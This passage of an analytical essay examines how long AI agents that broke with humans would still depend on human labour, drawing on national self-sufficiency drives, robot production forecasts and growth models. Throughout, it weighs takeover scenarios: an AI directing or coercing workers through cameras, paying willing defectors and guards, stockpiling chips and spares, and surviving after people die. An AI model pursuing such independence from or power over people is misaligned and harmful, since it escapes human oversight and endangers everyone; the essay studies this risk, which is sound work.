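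An AI agent that gained legal ownership of a supply chain could be in the same position, holding a court order in one country while a factory in another ignored it. But the Chinese plant could defy headquarters because it was in China, beyond the reach of a Dutch court and protected by a government. Its workers didn't need rare skills to do this. Workers whose own government had sided with the agent or lost power to it would not have that protection.

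### People with cameras and earpieces

In Cotra and Lee's imagined society, where an AI directs people through cameras and earpieces, the need premise is true because the AI needs human bodies. The treatment premise could still be false, because the AI supplies the knowledge, leaving workers little to withhold, and can check each step through the cameras as they take it. In the formula above, f would be high and C low.

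Whole industries in the Ruhr refused to work for an occupier, which gives some support to Lee's hope that people would not put up with this. But that resistance collapsed within a year even though a government was paying for it, and most people in wartime France never tried anything similar. Refusal would also be harder to organise if the AI could hear every conversation at work.

Directing workers closely has limits, because a camera doesn't show whether a bolt feels loose or a motor smells hot, and a resentful worker may notice such a problem and not mention it. Lee also points out that the work would be spread around the world, because somebody has to be at the mine in Chile to do what the machines there can't. An AI could instruct that person from anywhere, but it would need somebody or something nearby to make him obey.

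An AI would need human guards until machines could do that job. Germany could hold France with so few of its own men partly because French officials and police did much of the work. The AI would have to trust its guards with some power over the other workers, so it would have good reason to pay them well. The treatment premise may therefore hold for guards and informers but fail for the people they watch.

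The number of people the AI needs also affects how it could get their help. Cotra thinks that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" becomes a serious concern. Willing defectors would be safer for the AI because they would have less reason to hide a fault or damage a machine. If a thousand people each demanded a million dollars a year, the total would be a billion dollars, less than AI companies already spend on expert data. The AI could treat all thousand generously without needing to treat anyone else well.

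## What national self-sufficiency drives cost and how long they took

An AI agent that could neither hire nor force enough people to run its supply chain might try to supply itself. No AI system has done so, but several countries have tried to stop depending on foreign suppliers. Their experience provides figures for the cost premise and evidence on the duration premise, since it shows how long dependence lasted after a government decided to end it.

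| Case | Starting dependence | Trigger | Spending | Time | Result | Still imported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber | Nearly all rubber came from abroad | Japan's conquests in early 1942 | About $700 million on plants, then $2 million a day | 2 to 3 years | 670,268 tons in 1944 | Natural rubber for blending and aircraft tyres |
| Japan's rare earths | 90% from China | China's halt to exports in 2010 | A little over $1 billion at first | 14 years to 2024 | About 60% from China, or 80% on another count | Most rare earths |
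| Europe's Russian gas | 45% of gas imports | Invasion of Ukraine in 2022 | €210 billion planned by 2027, for all Russian fuels | 3 years | 12% of gas imports in 2025 | Some Russian gas, more from Norway and the US |
| China's chips | Most chips and advanced tools | Plans of 2014–2015, then US controls | Roughly $100 billion in national funds alone | Over 11 years, unfinished | 14% to 33% of chips in 2024, 35% of tools in 2025 | Many advanced chips and lithography machines |
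| Russia's airliners | 80% of the fleet | Sanctions in 2022 | Over 1 trillion roubles (€10 billion) planned | Over 4 years, unfinished | No MC-21 in passenger service by autumn 2026 | Parts for Western aircraft, through intermediaries |

The sums aren't strictly comparable. The rubber figures are estimates of actual costs, while the gas and aircraft figures are planned amounts. The Chinese figure leaves out local subsidies and companies' own investment.

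### Changing suppliers

Europe cut its Russian gas imports quickly because it could buy gas from other suppliers and didn't have to learn to make a replacement. According to the Polish research institute OSW (2026), the European Union imported more than 167 billion cubic metres of Russian gas in 2021 and 38.5 billion in 2024. Norway became its largest supplier, and Novaya Gazeta Europe's *EU approves plan to phase out Russian gas imports by 2028* (2025) reports that the market for liquefied gas, which travels by ship, doubled over the same period. Norwegian gas burns much like Russian gas, so households could keep their boilers.

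Some customers were harder to connect to other suppliers. In January 2026, Greece, Slovakia and Hungary were still receiving Russian gas through a pipeline under the Black Sea. The law described in the European Parliament's *EU to phase out imports of Russian gas* allows pipeline imports until 30 September 2027. The European Commission estimated in 2022 that ending Russian fuel imports would require an extra €210 billion of investment. That figure covers oil and coal as well as gas, but not the much higher prices Europeans paid for gas that year.

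Japan's effort took longer and achieved less. In 2010, after a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coast guard vessels near islands that both countries claim, China stopped exporting rare earths to Japan, metals used in the magnets in car motors. A trade official put together a package worth a little over $1 billion, and Khaleej Times quotes him as saying that critics thought he was asking for far too much. The trading company Sojitz and a government agency then invested in Lynas, an Australian mining company.

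China's share of Japan's rare earth supply had fallen from 90 to 58 per cent by 2024, according to Caixin Global (2026). Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What are the implications of China's latest rare earth export restrictions* puts it at 80 per cent of imports, probably because it counts different products or years. Sojitz began importing the scarcer "heavy" rare earths from Australia only in October 2025, according to Kitco's *Japan's Sojitz begins importing heavy rare earths from Australia* (2025). Japan was still exposed when China tightened its controls again in 2026.

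In both cases, people in one country replaced people in another. GIS Reports' *EU bans all Russian gas for good* warns that Europe can only shift its energy dependence to other unstable regions. Similarly, an AI agent that switched from one country's power company to another's would still need people, but the people it left could no longer count on it needing them. The other three cases are more relevant to how an agent might stop needing people altogether, because those countries tried to make the goods themselves.

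### Rubber under wartime pressure

Japan's conquest of South-East Asia cut the United States off from 97 per cent of its natural rubber supply. The government had about 634,000 tons in storage, enough for roughly ten months at the 1941 rate of use. It built 51 plants to make synthetic rubber from oil and alcohol. Field (2026) calculates in *The World War II US Rubber Famine* that building the plants and running them for two years cost over $2 billion, as much as the project to build the atomic bomb.

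Output of the main synthetic rubber rose from 3,721 tons in 1942 to 182,259 in 1943 and 670,268 in 1944, according to the polymer science website PSLC. The 1944 output nearly equalled the country's total use of all kinds of rubber that year. Before the cutoff, Fortune magazine had forecast that mass production would take 24 months and cost $100 million to $200 million, Time reported. The time forecast was roughly right, but the plants cost three and a half to seven times as much as predicted. The final programme may have been larger than the one Fortune had considered.

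The new rubber was also expensive and worse for many uses. It sold for 36 cents a pound during the war, while natural rubber had averaged about 10 cents in peacetime, according to Time. Manufacturers had to blend it with natural rubber for almost all products, which could take up to a third more labour. They couldn't use it in aircraft tyres at all. In 1944 the country had more synthetic rubber than it could use but almost ran out of natural rubber. The government had imposed a 35-mile-an-hour speed limit to save tyres.

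Much of this was avoidable. Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's lending, cancelled a synthetic rubber plan in February 1941 because he thought the plants were too expensive. Buying and storing enough natural rubber to replace all the synthetic rubber made during the war would have cost about $780 million by Field's estimate, a little over a third of what the government spent on synthetic rubber.

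This weakens the duration premise, because an AI agent could stockpile parts while people were still willing to sell them. AI Impacts expects chips in use to last five to seven years, and stored spares could keep the agent running longer. An agent with its own power and a large enough stock might keep running through a boycott for longer than the United States took to build its rubber industry. It would have to start stockpiling early, which Jones did not do.

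### An airliner with two hundred systems

About 80 per cent of Russia's airliners had come from abroad when it invaded Ukraine, and Western companies then stopped supplying planes, parts and repairs. Three years later, Russian airlines had added only 11 aircraft to a fleet of 865, according to *Wings Still Clipped?* (Salisbury, 2025). They kept most of the fleet flying by taking parts from other planes and buying more through intermediaries, but malfunctions tripled in 2023.

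Russia wants to replace its Airbus and Boeing jets with the MC-21. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) counted nearly 40 main partners in the jet's development, over half of them foreign. In 2022 the head of Rostec, the state company in charge, said that serial production would begin in 2024. Dengi.ua's *Import Substitution Collapses* reports that the date has slipped to 2027. The government had planned 270 of the aircraft by 2030, but www1.ru's *MC-21 Falls Short of Plans* (2025) gives a revised figure of 76.

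By October 2025, Russian engineers had replaced all but five of the MC-21's more than 200 systems. A year later, no MC-21 was carrying passengers, according to Centrum.cz's *Rusko chce s MC-21 vyzrát na Airbus i Boeing*. Engineers have to test each new system alone and then as part of the whole aircraft. In June 2026, the chief designer said test planes had made 101 of 232 required flights. By 8 October, they had made 115 of 301, according to 360.ru's *«Аэрофлот» ждет первые МС-21 в 2027 году*.

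If both counts cover the same programme, the number of test flights remaining rose from 131 to 186 during three and a half months of testing. The makers completed 14 flights in that time. At that rate, the remaining 186 would take almost four years, although the government plans to finish in summer 2027. The makers may well fly more often, but they have already missed several target dates.

The programme has had some success. Russia certified a smaller propeller plane, the Il-114-300, and a new jet engine in 2026, according to *Российская замена Airbus и Boeing* (2026). Lack of money may also explain some of the delay. The Insider counted 363 lawsuits against the company that makes the MC-21, worth a total of 21.2 billion roubles. Many were from suppliers, which an industry source said the company couldn't pay.

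### China's chips after eleven years

China set up a national chip fund in 2014 and published its Made in China 2025 plan the next year. The fund raised nearly 690 billion yuan, or roughly $100 billion, in three rounds in 2014, 2019 and 2024. The United States restricted sales to the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2019 and to China's whole chip industry in 2022.

The Chinese government aimed to make at least 70 per cent of the country's chips at home by 2025. Goldman Sachs estimated that Chinese suppliers met about 14 per cent of demand by value in 2024 and would meet about 37 per cent by 2030 (The Korea Times, 2026). TrendForce (2026) reports that the newspaper Nikkei's sources put the 2024 share at 33 per cent, presumably using a different method. Both 2024 figures are far below the target. Kwang and Lee report in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that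 China's best phone chip of late 2025 performed like the one in a three-year-old flagship phone.

Progress on the machines that make chips has been faster. Van Gerven (2026), in *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*, reports that the Chinese-made share rose by ten percentage points in 2025. Lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon, are the hardest to replace. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and export controls keep these machines out of China.

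The next best type, immersion lithography, sends longer-wavelength light through a film of water. In July 2026, news emerged that a Chinese company had begun producing these machines. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) points out that only a month earlier, the AI Futures Project had forecast commercial-scale production for the mid-2030s. The forecast may still prove partly right. Soha's *Cuộc đua máy quang khắc* cites a Reuters report that the company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and notes that no chipmaker had confirmed using one in production. Fitting a completely new machine into a production line usually takes at least two years.

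China is further behind on EUV. It has a prototype built with parts from older ASML machines, and TrendForce cites sources who consider 2030 a realistic date for the first working chips. UBS analysts don't expect China to make practical EUV machines within a decade. *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) describes a Chinese company whose low-power EUV light source produces just over 15 watts, whereas commercial machines need hundreds. The company's staff expected serial production of its main prototype to take another three to five years.

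In a widely cited 2021 estimate, the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group calculated that making every major region fully self-sufficient in chips would require at least $1 trillion in extra upfront investment and raise chip prices by 35 to 65 per cent. The association had reason to make complete self-sufficiency look expensive and modest subsidies look sensible. It represents American chip companies, which sell worldwide, would lose customers if each region supplied itself, and were asking Congress for subsidies at the time.

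Even if the estimate is right, the cost is a weak barrier for AI agents. The estimate covers several parallel supply chains, and a group of agents might need only one. If chips are half the cost of a data centre, a rise of 35 to 65 per cent in their price adds 17.5 to 32.5 per cent to the total. An agent that feared losing its supply might be willing to pay that. China's eleven years of effort suggest that time and know-how are bigger obstacles than money.

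### What made some attempts faster

The cost and length of a self-sufficiency drive seem to depend most on how many things have to work together. If an aircraft has 200 systems and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of being ready on time, the chance that all of them are ready is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Natural gas needs terminals and pipelines, but nobody has to redesign 200 parts to fit it.

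High percentages of domestic parts can therefore be misleading. The Chinese company SMEE claims to source over 90 per cent of the key components in some of its lithography machines domestically, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). It would still depend on foreign suppliers if even one of the other key components had no domestic substitute. Similarly, an AI agent whose robots did 195 of the 200 jobs at a power station would still need humans if any of the other five jobs were essential. Humans would keep some bargaining power until robots could do every essential job, though few humans might be needed by then.

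A familiar process also helps, as the American rubber programme shows. The main ingredient was butadiene, a gas that chemists could make from either alcohol or petroleum. Standard Oil favoured petroleum, which was cheaper in the long run and would give the company a market for its by-products, but nobody had tested its process on a large scale. The three big alcohol plants all opened in 1943 and exceeded their planned output, while the three largest petroleum plants opened in 1944 and fell short of theirs. By June 1944, alcohol plants had made about three quarters of all the butadiene.

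Substitutes can save years only if they are ready when needed. Before the war, Army Major Dwight Eisenhower had recommended growing guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber. Congress paid for planting in March 1942, but guayule takes four years to mature, and farmers ploughed most of it under before it could yield much.

Tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing a job and never fully write down, slows replacement even when the product is available to copy. TrendForce's *ASML EUV Dominance & China's Semiconductor Equipment Push* (2025) argues that China can't succeed merely by copying ASML's machines, because ASML has three decades of data from factories that use them. Engineers who study a captured machine may learn the shape of a mirror, but not which earlier mirrors failed or why.

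Buyers who will tolerate a higher price or a worse product can also move sooner. The United States accepted rubber that cost over three times the usual peacetime price because it would otherwise have had hardly any. Neil Shah, an analyst whom Kwang and Lee quote, thinks China's ability to fund chipmaking without worrying about returns makes it partly immune to sanctions. Japanese manufacturers were under less pressure to pay more once China resumed exports, which probably helps explain why they still bought so much from China 14 years later.

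The duration premise is strongest for chips, which AI depends on and which China has found so hard to replace. It is weaker for goods such as gas, which many suppliers sell in much the same form. Governments also paid far more than the old price when they feared being cut off, as we would expect from the hold-up problem.

### Whether export restrictions backfire

A restriction can speed up the replacement it was meant to prevent. Like the threat of hold-up, it makes an expensive domestic substitute worth having, but it also creates customers for that substitute. A Chinese chipmaker that can't buy a Dutch machine has to try an unproven Chinese one, which it would otherwise have little reason to struggle with, and the manufacturer learns from its complaints.

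Financial News (2026) puts China's market for chipmaking equipment at $55.9 billion in 2025. At that size, a ten-percentage-point rise in the domestic share would shift about $5.6 billion a year in sales to Chinese manufacturers and give them more opportunity to learn from their customers.

Many observers think export controls are speeding up China's progress toward semiconductor self-sufficiency. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* attributes the switch to Chinese equipment to public investment, purchasing rules and fear of losing foreign supplies. *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency* (Ma, 2026) also credits the controls, but it appeared in China Daily, a state newspaper with an interest in persuading Americans that controls don't work.

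The timing supports the claim only in part. China launched its chip fund five years before the United States restricted Huawei, so it would have tried to replace foreign chips anyway. It also reportedly lets chipmakers expand only if they buy at least half of their new equipment from domestic suppliers, which could raise the domestic share even without foreign controls. Beijing might not have adopted that rule if it had trusted foreign suppliers, but we can't know what it would have done without the restrictions.

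Chinese manufacturers now supply over 40 per cent of the machines that etch silicon and deposit thin films on it, but they still can't supply a working EUV machine. Shah thinks the controls slowed China's most advanced chips, particularly for AI, at least in the short term. The controls have probably sped up the replacement of imports where Chinese products were already close to good enough, and delayed China where its products were far behind.

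A threatened customer can also move closer to the supplier. After China stopped its rare earth exports in 2010, some Japanese magnet makers built factories in China to secure their supply. According to Washinmura's *China's Rare Earth Exports Stall, Japan Scrambles for Alternatives* (2026), this helped China's magnet industry grow, and Japan's government feared in 2026 that it would happen again.

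If AI agents respond as Chinese chipmakers did, people would gain most by withholding things that agents are years away from making. Withholding routine repairs when robots can almost do them would mainly give the agents a reason to finish developing those robots.

### What countries had that AI agents lack

All five drives began with a human workforce. The United States had no large synthetic rubber industry in 1941, but it had chemists, welders and lorry drivers who could build one. An AI agent that broke with humans would lack workers for every task at once. Denain and Rivière (2026) report in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that creating the American rubber industry from almost nothing took four years, and they assume that human workers run the factories even in their estimates for robot production. In this respect, the five cases understate how long AI agents would need.

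Countries could also keep trading for whatever they hadn't replaced. The Chinese EUV prototype contains ASML parts, and Russia obtains Western aircraft parts indirectly. The United States avoided running out of natural rubber in 1944 only because Britain agreed to share Ceylon's output. An AI agent that had lost all human cooperation could not get missing parts or materials this way.

AI agents would have advantages too. Unlike Russia and China, they might not need to rediscover other people's technology. If agents already work inside chip factories and power companies, they may have the drawings, software and maintenance records, and would have to replace only the people.

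AI agents could also share skills much faster than people can. If learning to run a new machine took 10,000 day-long trials, a single machine would need 27 years, but a hundred machines run by copies of one model could share every result and finish in 100 days. Human engineers can pool results too, but they have to explain what they learned, and rival companies keep secrets. Copying could therefore remove much of the protection that tacit knowledge now gives people.

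AI agents would still have to physically build the first hundred machines, and some tests take a fixed time. Russia's new jet engine is supposed to reach a working life of more than 3,000 hours by the end of 2027. Proving that one engine lasts 3,000 hours takes 125 days of continuous running, and using more copies of an AI model wouldn't shorten the test.

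## How soon AI could do without human physical labour

AI agents that broke with humans would need machines to do the work people do now, so the duration premise depends largely on how soon there could be enough capable machines.

Self-sufficient AI could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, notes that this would take more than intelligence. If people had always run the power stations, AI systems might understand them perfectly but have no robots there to run them when the people died.

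### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds that an industry might cross on the way to full automation.

An industry reaches adequacy when its machines can produce something, however little, without any people. Farming is nowhere near this, because the combine harvesters would stand still if every farm worker left. An industry reaches parity when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people. Farming hasn't reached this either, because losing the machines would probably destroy well over 90 per cent of the harvest, but losing the farmers would destroy all of it. An industry reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached this stage, because a computer playing alone wins more games for the same money than a computer with a human partner.

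Cotra applies these thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which includes mines, chip factories and power plants. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, if it hasn't already, then parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. Production would follow as companies deployed AI widely enough and built enough machines for it to control.

Adequacy in AI production falls slightly short of self-sufficiency. Suppose 20 per cent of the machines wear out each year. If the machines can build only 10 per cent of their number each year without human help, they have reached adequacy, but their population shrinks by 10 per cent a year and halves in under seven years. If they can build 25 per cent, the population grows by 5 per cent a year and could last indefinitely.

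If AI became self-sufficient, the need premise would be false. The cost premise might hold for longer, because people could still do some jobs more cheaply than robots. It would fail at supremacy, when feeding and coordinating human workers would cost more than their work was worth.

### A factory that makes its own parts

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study examined whether a factory on the Moon could build copies of itself. Its report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory that would use only local materials. The main difficulty was closure, the engineers' term for a factory's ability to supply itself with all the materials, parts and assembly techniques it needs. We can measure closure as the share of its own parts that a factory makes.

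Saying that a machine can reproduce means little without such a measure. The mathematician John von Neumann had imagined a machine that lived in a sea of spare parts, picked out the ones listed on its instruction tape and joined them into a duplicate. The parts were already made, so the machine never had to make a motor or refine any metal. The NASA team considered an even easier case, in which a robot "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete.

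Self-reproduction was attractive because it was fast. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes an earlier NASA workshop that considered making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. An ordinary 100-ton factory would have taken 6,000 years, but one that copied itself would have taken less than 20. If the number of factories doubled every year, there would be 1,024 after ten years, and together they could make the cells in about six more years.

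A factory can grow this fast without becoming independent of Earth. Suppose it makes 96 per cent of its own parts by weight, so each new 100-ton factory needs 4 tons from Earth. Once there are 1,024 factories, doubling their number takes 4,096 tons of deliveries. If those deliveries include the chips that control the machinery, the new factories can't run without them.

The NASA team planned to improve closure step by step. A robot would first assemble another robot from finished circuit cards and joints, then from smaller parts such as motors and bearings, and eventually build the machines that make those parts. NASA never funded the plan. Robotic arms now help make other robots, but they use parts from factories that people run.

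### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of happening within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree less about AI's intelligence than these figures suggest. In their conversation, Cotra recalls Lee writing that AI might well have the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. Lee's doubts are mostly about the physical world.

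Lee's first argument is about hands. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it, which is much harder for a robot than dancing. Cotra suspects that robots are clumsy mainly because their control software is poor. Binder supports her by pointing out that amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers on a cable and no sense of touch. People have also used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, supplying the intelligence themselves. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Hands therefore seem unlikely to account for a forty-year difference.

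Reliability is a better reason for doubt. A human body can work for decades, while a robot may need a new elbow motor after a week. Suppose repairing a robot takes ten days of robot work, including making the parts. If each robot breaks down after seven days, the robots can't keep up with their own repairs. Repairs take a tenth of their work if they last 100 days, and 1 per cent if they last 1,000. A robot that breaks down often can still be profitable while people repair it, so robot sales could rise for years before robots could maintain themselves.

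Lee has seen promising machines spread slowly before. Six years before the conversation, he wrote that Starship's wheeled robots, which carry lunches along pavements, seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but the robots are still uncommon. He suspects that maintenance costs and thin profits held them back. Self-driving cars also took much longer than he expected to go from handling 99 per cent of situations correctly to being reliable enough. These examples count against forecasts of rapid change, though delivering lunches is much less profitable than making AI chips, and robots in a closed factory don't have to avoid children in the street.

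Cotra thinks AI could acquire the tacit knowledge of chip engineers in two ways. Companies could train AI systems on the work because automating it would be profitable, or the systems could become intelligent enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee asks why a chip factory would gain much from replacing its staff, since machines probably do most of the routine work already and people are there to handle breakdowns. Cotra answers that TSMC isn't expanding fast enough to meet demand for AI chips. If a shortage of trained staff is slowing new factories, automation would be worth far more to their owners than the wages it saved.

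The last source of disagreement is the many small jobs scattered around the world, such as climbing telephone poles and crawling under floors to connect cables. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs with specialised machines and hire people for the rest, because that will be cheaper than buying humanoid robots. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn many odd jobs together, just as language models learned programming and conversation at around the same time.

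Cotra also considers a route that doesn't rely on large robots. Highly intelligent AI systems could direct people and robots in laboratory research until they develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could take decades. This disagreement is one reason her forecast is so much earlier than his, and nobody has good data to settle it.

### How many robots factories could make

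Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, but they don't trust the trend to continue, because the numbers were tiny and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Production of four-legged robots, which already do useful inspection work, reached about 81,000 and had been doubling every ten months.

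The part most likely to limit humanoid production is the precision reducer, which sits between a motor and a joint and turns fast, weak rotation into slower, stronger rotation. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers of several kinds. Six of these are planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry used any. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. Robots with very dexterous hands could need at least three times as many reducers each. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière expect production to grow.

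Factories also take time to build. With unlimited funding, a robot factory could open in six to nine months in China, whereas most Western countries would need more than two years. Converting a car plant takes six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building those factories would take around 40,000 people, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000.

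Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become good enough at the end of 2027 to cause a huge rise in demand. They think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if suppliers expand aggressively, and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Their estimates mostly leave out robots that help to build more robots.

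We can compare this range with Cotra's guess that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems. Suppose the number is 30 million, each robot replaces one person, and robots last five years. If factories made 3 million robots a year, the number of working robots would level off at 15 million, because 3 million would then wear out each year. At 10 million a year, there would be 30 million after three years.

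Fewer robots might be enough, because one that worked around the clock could cover three eight-hour shifts, which would reduce the number needed from 30 million to 10 million. Many of the people in Cotra's guess also do desk work that AI could do without a body. But other customers would want robots too, and making and repairing millions of robots would add jobs that the guess doesn't include. Neither Cotra nor Lee has counted the workers needed, and Cotra's guess is very rough. Lee also suggests tens of millions for a society in which people carry out an AI's instructions, but says he doesn't know whether the true figure is millions or hundreds of millions.

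### How fast an automated economy could grow

Binder asks how quickly machines could multiply once they did all the work. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the ore, electricity and machining needed to make aluminium. Other tables show how much equipment each industry has. Binder replaces human workers with the robots and chips needed to do their jobs, and calculates how fast the whole system could grow if it used its output to expand.

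Suppose a factory has machines worth 100 and produces machines worth 150 a year. It spends 80 on materials and electricity and 10 on replacing worn-out equipment. The remaining 60 can go into new machines, so capacity grows by 60 per cent a year and doubles in about a year and a half. In a real economy, the calculation has to balance every industry at once, because extra robot factories are useless without enough steel and power.

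Binder finds that a fully automated economy using American methods from 2017 could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. Today's economy grows much more slowly, partly because people consume about four fifths of what it produces and because extra factories are of little use without extra workers to run them. A fully automated economy would not have this second limit, since its factories could make the workers too.

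The economy would first have to build the robots and automated factories, which would take several years. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's more technical series, finds that even with full reinvestment, energy production could not double in the first two years after full automation. It would take about four years to double and about two more to double again. Machinery production could double within months because it is now a small part of the economy, but energy production is already large and expensive to expand.

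Binder also sorts the tasks that people do in the occupations such an economy would need. More than half would disappear or a remote worker could do them. About a third need movement and manual dexterity, 6 per cent consist of operating machines such as cranes, and 8 per cent consist of inspecting or measuring things. He expects repairs to be among the hardest jobs to automate, especially when a worker has to find a connector by touch inside a cabinet. He guesses that today's robots could not do a few per cent of the tasks, even with human-level AI controlling them, but he did not test the tasks one by one.

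All these estimates start from AI that can already do human cognitive work at a competitive cost. In August 2026, Binder wrote that current systems were not close to this, and that he had failed to automate his own job. A forum user who reposted an interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), commented that his analyses show such an explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood", which seems fair. A country or company might also choose to spend the extra output on homes and hospitals instead of more factories.

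Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, reaches a similar growth rate by a rougher method. It divides the process into three stages. First, AI directs human workers and makes them more productive. Then robots replace the workers and build more robots. Finally, very small machines take over, and their numbers might double within days or weeks.

The first stage would make human physical labour more useful, at least for a time. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that direction from AI could double the output of individual workers, and that better organisation could triple the output of firms. Office workers moving to manual jobs could double output again. Together these would multiply output by twelve, which they round to about ten.

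For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it cost $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because new factories cost more than rented space and take time to build, then shorten it to about a year because AI would lower other costs. They also get about a year when they compare the output of American factories with the value of their equipment. But their estimate for the real world, rather than this hypothetical case, is "a few years", so the one-year figure is less certain than it looks.

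The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that fully automating production would sharply raise growth, even if people still did all the research. However, the estimates rest on very different assumptions about AI.

| Source | Estimate | Assumption about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Self-sufficiency more likely than not within 10 years | AI becomes much more intelligent and learns physical jobs from training or by trial and error |
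| Lee | Median of 50 years to self-sufficiency | AI may be intelligent enough within 10 years, but robot bodies take much longer |
| Denain and Rivière | 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, perhaps 5 to 10 million | Robots become very useful at the end of 2027, and people run the factories |
| Binder | Output doubles about yearly, after a build-out of several years | AI can do all human cognitive work and operate robots |
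| Forethought | Robots double in about a year at first | Cheap AI controls robots as well as people control their bodies |

Only Cotra and Lee forecast when AI will stop needing people. The others estimate how fast production could grow once AI or robots are capable enough, so a doubling time of one year isn't evidence that independence is one year away.

### One task in twenty

Binder argues that if robots could do all but one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could all move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before a shortage of workers limited it.

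Suppose a thousand people do twenty equally demanding tasks, fifty on each, and produce 100 units of output. Machines then take over nineteen of the tasks. If all thousand people can learn the remaining task, they can do twenty times as much of it, and output can rise to 2,000 units. But if that task is essential and the people leave, output falls to zero, as it would have before automation. By Cotra's test, this economy has not even reached adequacy.

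An economy can therefore grow without becoming less dependent on people. At an output of 2,000, it still needs a thousand people, though each now supports twenty times as much production. If the AI agents in charge were content with the original output of 100, they would need only fifty people. Agents that wanted more output might thus depend on more people for as long as the last task still required human labour.

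An economy that doubled every year would grow twentyfold in a little over four years, and Binder expects the final tasks to be automatable by then. His input-output tables can't support this guess about AI's future abilities. The guess matters because growth depends heavily on automating new tasks. The economists Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines still getting better at the tasks they already did. Once everybody was working on the last task, improving the machines on the other nineteen would likewise add very little.

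The incentive to automate the last task would also be strong. At an output of 2,000, replacing those thousand people would remove the limit on all further growth, so AI agents or their owners could afford to spend far more on automating this task than on any of the first nineteen.

### Running without people

If people left, AI agents would need to become self-sufficient before their equipment failed. The time they had to do so would depend on how long data centres and power grids could run unattended.

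A gas power station stops when nobody keeps gas flowing through the pipeline, and a coal station stops when it has burned its stock. Solar panels need no fuel, but a data centre running on them still needs working batteries, pumps and switches. Suppose it has 200 essential parts, each of which fails once every ten years on average. A part then fails about every 18 days, and the first failure has an even chance of coming within 13 days. If every part has a spare that switches on automatically, the site keeps running until a part and its spare have both failed, and it has an even chance of lasting about ten months.

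Such a precaution requires no new science. AI Impacts argues that an AI would doom itself by killing everyone too soon, and one reader complained that this argument overlooks many obvious partial solutions of this kind. Another is to store chips. If an AI ran only a tenth of its chips at a time and kept the others switched off, chips that last five to seven years in use might serve it for around sixty, provided that the idle ones didn't decay. It would think more slowly or run fewer copies, but it would gain decades to learn how to make more chips.

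Those decades would help AI agents only if they started with enough robots. Suppose they needed 10 million robots to run a complete supply chain and had 10,000 when people disappeared. If the number of robots doubled every year, the agents would have enough after about ten years. If it doubled every two years, they would need about twenty. In both cases, the first 10,000 robots would have to repair themselves, keep the power on and make every part of the next 10,000, including the reducers and chips. With no robots at all, a stockpile of chips would only delay the agents' shutdown.

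An untested plan of this kind would still be risky because, as AI Impacts points out, even a robot with perfect hands would have to learn each job, as people do. But the risk falls as companies install more robots and stock more spare parts for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Signs that dependence is shrinking

Cotra would most like to see a detailed map of the AI production stack, showing what people and robots do at each stage and how many people AI systems could lose without being affected. She would track that number over time. Knowing that 60 per cent of tasks were automated would be much less informative, because the remaining tasks might need ten thousand people or ten million.

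Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch in robotics, including how many humanoids companies make and how good the robots' hands are. Lee pays special attention to cost and ease of repair. He would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. If specialised robots improved but companies made few humanoids, he would expect people to remain essential for the last 1 per cent of many jobs. Cotra gives more weight to automation that takes over further stages of the stack, whatever shape the robots are.

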